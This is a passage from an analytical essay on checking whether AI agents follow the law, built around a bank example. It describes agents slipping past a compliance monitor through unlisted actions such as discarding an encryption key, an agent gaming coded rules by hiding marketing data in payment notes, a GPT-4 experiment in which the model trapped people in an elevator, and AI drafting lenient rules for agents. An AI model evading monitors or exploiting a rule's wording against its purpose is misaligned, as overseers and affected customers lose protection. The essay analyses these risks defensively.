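Patel and colleagues note that these differences favour governments and companies, though they did not design the questions to test for that. The models also varied less than people on most questions. The models almost always answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home. The researchers describe this as treating a standard like a fixed limit.

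They think such answers are unlikely to be in the models' training data, but some might be. California law presumes that 24 hours' notice is reasonable, and US immigration law sets a 90-day period for removals. A model that has learned one of these numbers might report a conflict when a landlord gives two hours' notice because a pipe has burst. With more facts, it might also do better than in this test, where the questions contained almost none.

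*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a study of Thai bar-exam marking, found the same narrowing among models acting as graders. Three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers. The examiners and models agreed well where the marking regulations settled how to grade. Where the regulations did not, the examiners split between two coherent readings, but 22 of the 26 models gave grades in or near the majority's range.

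A bank that polled several models about the former customer's emails could therefore get a unanimous answer to a question that lawyers disagree on. It would be safer for the lawyers who formalize the law to mark imprecise terms, such as "necessary" and "undue delay". Any verdict that depends on a marked term could then carry a label, however confident the models are. This won't catch a term that looked precise until an unforeseen case arose, as "vehicle" did.

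### Actions nobody listed

The bank's monitor can identify which tools delete files, edit files or send messages. Suppose the bank's agent encrypts a passport copy and discards the key, or moves the copy to a folder that empties itself after 30 days. The bank loses the document even though the agent never calls the deletion tool.

Categories of data can also be unclear in new cases. Suppose the agent summarizes the former customer's finances to help it answer later letters, and the summary repeats details of her payments. The lawyers who listed the protected records didn't consider whether such a summary is a transaction record, because no agent was writing summaries when they made the list.

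A monitor has to either allow or block any action it can't classify. LeanGuard blocks these actions, which is safer but stops some legitimate work. Blocking them all also makes a monitor stricter than the law, which generally permits whatever it doesn't forbid.

A better defence is to check what an action does instead of what it is called. The monitor could run the command on a copy of the bank's files, then test whether every protected document is still there and opens. This would catch the discarded key, but it would miss the self-emptying folder unless the test also moved the clock forward by a month. The bank also can't test effects outside its own systems this way, such as what happens after an email reaches a customer.

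### Facts the checker cannot observe

Many laws make a person's state of mind part of the offence, and databases don't record it. Suppose an employee asks the agent to delete every record whose retention period has ended. This is normally routine, but it may be an offence if she has just heard that the police are about to ask for those records. The command, files and dates are identical in both cases, so the agent can't use them to tell the cases apart.

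The checker could infer intent from behaviour. Realists about mental states ask what somebody has in mind, while interpretivists attribute whatever intention best explains their behaviour. Participants at the workshop covered in Lawfare's proceedings were evenly split between the two views about humans, but most favoured some form of interpretivism for AI systems. Under interpretivism, a mass deletion the day after a prosecutor's letter arrives is evidence of a motive. The checker should flag it to a compliance officer, but the deletion can't establish a conflict, because an employee who knew nothing of the letter might have sent the same command.

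If the agent chose the deletion on its own, it may be unclear whose intent matters. Kolt and colleagues caution that intent is a human-centred concept and may not suit AI systems. Lawmakers can sometimes avoid the problem by not requiring human intent. According to the proceedings, the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices cover systems that manipulate people even if no human meant them to.

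Other decisive facts emerge only after the check. The bank's agent might lawfully export a customer list for an audit, and a month later somebody might use the same file for advertising. The problem is larger in the law of war, which mainly regulates how people use weapons, not how they design them. Inspecting a weapon therefore rarely establishes whether a particular attack would be lawful. The attack also has to be proportionate to its military advantage, and the proceedings describe proportionality as very hard to represent formally.

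Some facts the checker needs concern people outside the exchange. The former customer's transaction records name others who sent her money. If she asks for a copy of her file, the bank has to consider their privacy too, but the checker can't tell from the records whether disclosure would put any of them in danger.

The bank can narrow these gaps by asking for more information. It could require the employee to declare that she knows of no investigation, which at least makes somebody answerable if the declaration is false. It could also attach a permitted purpose and expiry date to every exported file, and run a new check for each later use. But neither measure helps if the employee lies, or once an unprotected copy leaves the bank's systems.

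### Breaches that no single checker can see

In the United States, banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Splitting a sum to avoid the report is a crime, even across several banks. Suppose a shop owner avoids the report by depositing $18,000 in cash as $6,000 at each of three banks. Each bank's checker finds an ordinary deposit below the limit, because the breach depends on both the combination of deposits and the owner's reason for splitting them.

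Inside one organisation, a shared record can solve much of this. In an earlier test, simulated business agents jointly exceeded a payment cap. Each could have reserved part of the cap in a shared record before paying, and once none was left, the next agent would have had to stop. This works for money, working hours and any other quantity that can be totalled.

Checking is harder when the relevant knowledge is divided among several agents. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a startup founder who leaves market research, product design and the investor presentation to three AI agents. Suppose the research agent discovers that a rival already sells the product, but the presentation agent never receives this information and tells investors that there is no competition. Fraud usually requires the person who makes a false statement to know that it is false, or not to care whether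 it is, but here the agent that makes the statement lacks the information another agent has. A checker could detect the mismatch only by comparing the presentation with everything the other agents had found.

Privacy, bank-secrecy and competition law also restrict what separate organisations can tell each other, so the three banks can't simply publish a joint list of their customers' deposits. A public authority that receives data from all three may be able to connect the deposits, but usually only after they have been made.

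### Laws that contradict each other

In 2007, the Austrian bank BAWAG closed the accounts of Cuban customers while an American investment firm was buying it. The US embargo on Cuba also binds foreign companies that Americans own or control. But a 1996 EU regulation, known as the blocking statute, forbids companies in the EU from complying with that embargo. Austria opened proceedings against the bank.

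| BAWAG's options | EU law | US law |
|---|---|---|
| Close the accounts | Conflict | No conflict |
| Keep the accounts | No conflict | Conflict |
| Keep the accounts and ask the US for an exemption | No conflict | Conflict until the US grants it |

A solver given both countries' rules together would find them inconsistent, just as it would after a coding mistake. The checker should therefore test the recommendation against each country's law separately and report both verdicts. "Undetermined" would be the wrong verdict because both laws are clear.

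Legal systems often provide ways to resolve conflicts between laws. Within the United States, federal law overrides conflicting state law, as He and colleagues note. The blocking statute lets a company ask the European Commission for permission to comply with the US sanctions if refusing would seriously harm its interests. BAWAG obtained an exemption from the US authorities and reopened the accounts. A good flag would list such procedures along with the two conflicts.

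Without an exemption, there may be no authority that both countries accept. If a designer ranked one country's law above the other's, as a rulebook ranks a car's duties, the checker would always choose an option, but the ranking would express the company's preference about which law to break, and the other country would have no reason to respect it. Kolt and colleagues raise the related question of who may decide which jurisdiction's law an AI system follows, and list legislators, courts, developers and users as candidates. When the two laws do contradict each other, the decision should at least go to someone who can answer for it in both countries.

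### Keeping to the wording and defeating the purpose

Suppose the bank rewards its agent for keeping as much marketing data as the law allows. The checker protects transaction records from deletion for five years, so the agent copies the former customer's marketing preferences into the notes on her last payment. The checker then classifies the preferences as part of a transaction record and blocks their deletion. The customer loses the benefit of Article 17 even though the agent has satisfied every coded rule.

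Kolt quotes a broader version of this worry from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI system all the world's laws and financial data, with the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier expected it to find many new loopholes, some beyond human comprehension. All of them would pass a checker that tests only the wording of the law.

A law's wording can also forbid something its purpose would allow. The legal theorist Lon Fuller answered Hart's example with one in which citizens want to mount a wartime truck in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but a monument on a pedestal doesn't endanger anyone or make any noise. A checker that follows only the wording would stop the citizens and approve the bank's agent.

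One response is to build agents that respect a law's purpose without being forced to. Kolt contrasts two attitudes to law. Oliver Wendell Holmes, a US judge, suggested looking at law like a "bad man" who cares only about what will happen to him if he breaks it. Hart thought that people in a working legal system also use rules as standards for judging their own conduct. An agent with the second attitude wouldn't hide the preferences among the payment notes. But Kolt doubts that developers can produce this attitude, partly because AI systems tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement without achieving the goal behind it.

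A designer could instead have a second model ask what each rule is for and whether the action undermines that purpose. This would probably catch the copied preferences, because undermining the rule is the only explanation for moving them into the notes. It would also produce false alarms, because people are often legally allowed to arrange their affairs to their own advantage. For example, a saver may put money into a pension purely to reduce her tax bill. A possible compromise is to let the purpose check raise flags but not return a conflict by itself, so that a person decides whether the law was intended to give that advantage.

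### Enforcing the law too strictly

Many people worry about the opposite failure, in which checkers enforce the law more thoroughly than legislators intended. Legislators write rules knowing that police and regulators will overlook some breaches. Lawfare's proceedings point out that people often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. They also discuss research on replacing selective enforcement of the GDPR with automated monitoring, a change that could make rarely applied rules suddenly affect everyone.

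Kolt adds that perfect enforcement could make civil disobedience against an unjust law impossible and the law harder to reform. Courts often consider whether a law is valid only after someone has broken it. New York's ruling on housing vouchers, for instance, came from the state's case against a landlord. If software had prevented every landlord from refusing vouchers, the question might have taken much longer to reach a court.

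The proceedings suggest that the required rigor can vary, and that for many laws it should probably be less than perfect. A bank might block the destruction of evidence but only add a note when a letter goes out a day late. This is sensible, but it gives whoever sets the levels of rigor a power that normally belongs to legislators, prosecutors and judges. A company would be tempted to relax the rules that cost it the most.

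It helps to vary the response to a breach without changing the verdict that it is a breach. The log should record the late letter as a conflict even if nobody stops the letter. Regulators can then see which breaches the company tolerates and object, which they couldn't do if the checker reclassified minor breaches as lawful. However, a regulator could use a full log to punish every trivial breach, and companies might respond by checking less.

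### Interpretive methods from courts and lawyers

Courts have dealt with vague and conflicting texts for centuries, so several researchers propose borrowing their methods. He et al. begin with an experiment in which GPT-4 controlled an elevator and had to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. After hearing of a deadly virus and a lockdown, the model trapped a couple in the elevator to protect them. When the researchers told it that time had passed, it interpreted the same laws differently and released the couple, because keeping them there might now do more harm.

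One proposed remedy revises an ambiguous rule until interpreters disagree less about it, much as a government agency turns a broad statute into detailed regulations. A second leaves the rule alone and tells the model how to interpret it, using principles that judges apply to statutes. In tests on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, each remedy significantly reduced disagreement among a panel of interpreters.

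However, interpreters can agree on a reading that is wrong. They will agree to keep the ambulance out if they all have to read the park rule literally, and to let it in if they all have to follow the rule's purpose. Somebody still has to choose the method, and judges disagree about which is right. The bank also can't revise Article 17. It can write a stricter internal rule, such as erasing data within 14 days, but a regulator or court may read "undue delay" differently.

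Precedents offer more guidance because they show how courts applied the words to actual facts. Kolt and colleagues describe systems that store earlier decisions and reason from the most similar ones. If a court has already allowed a fire engine into a park that bans vehicles, an ambulance is an easy case. But it can be hard to decide which similarities count. An ambulance is like an ice-cream van in size and engine, but like a doctor on foot in purpose. Kolt and colleagues think AI systems can't yet make the complex moral judgments this involves. Judicial opinions are also incomplete, because judges often leave out some of the reasoning behind a decision.

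A checker could skip the reasoning and predict what a court would decide. The workshop's participants considered this a crucial task for law-following AI, and it is useful in practice because the court's decision would bind the bank. The checker could report, say, a 70% chance that a court would let the bank keep the customer's emails. But a new kind of dispute has few past decisions to predict from. Judges may also be influenced by fairness and sympathy. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes experiments by Eric Posner and his collaborators on whether decision-makers respond to these or follow rules strictly. A prediction that ignored sympathy could be wrong in cases where a strict reading of the rules seems cruel.

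A prediction also doesn't justify the bank's decision. If the bank deletes the emails because its software estimated 70%, and then loses in court, the estimate doesn't excuse the mistake. A customer who wants to contest the decision needs reasons she can respond to.

Referring the case to a lawyer avoids some of these problems, since a lawyer can ask for missing facts, contact the regulator and take responsibility for the advice. The main drawback is the time it takes. If the bank refers 2% of 10,000 recommendations, and each takes a lawyer 15 minutes, that is 50 hours of work. The bank can reduce this by storing each answer as an internal precedent, so that the checker refers only cases that differ in some important way. Deciding which differences are important again requires judgment, so a lawyer should review a sample of the cases that the checker treats as settled. If no court has ruled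 on the question, the lawyer, like the checker, can only give an opinion.

### AI systems that help to make the law

All of these remedies assume that the law comes from outside the system being checked. Kolt argues that this may not remain true. In 2023, a city government in Brazil used AI to draft legislation. The United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to do so nationally, and some US federal judges already use AI when researching and drafting opinions.

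An AI system that helps write or enforce the rules it is subject to could weaken them. Kolt's example is an agent that drafts lenient cryptocurrency regulations, which make it easier for agents to trade online. A checker would find no conflict, because the trades would comply with the new regulations. Kolt also considers AI systems that make rules faster than people can learn them, or write them in terms people can't understand. A lawyer could then no longer confirm that the checker's version of a rule was correct.

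This is largely a forecast about systems much more capable than today's. A similar problem already exists among people, since companies lobby for laws that suit them and legislators are subject to the laws they pass. Voters and courts limit this to some extent, and they could do the same for AI-drafted laws if people had time to read and debate them first. The speed and scale of AI drafting might make that difficult.

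A more immediate risk is shared bias, which can arise even if no AI system pursues an interest of its own. Kolt expects that agents in different legal roles will often run on the same few underlying models, and so share their biases. If a ministry uses one of these models to draft a regulation and the bank uses the same one to check compliance, the model is likely to miss the same loopholes in the check that it missed while drafting.
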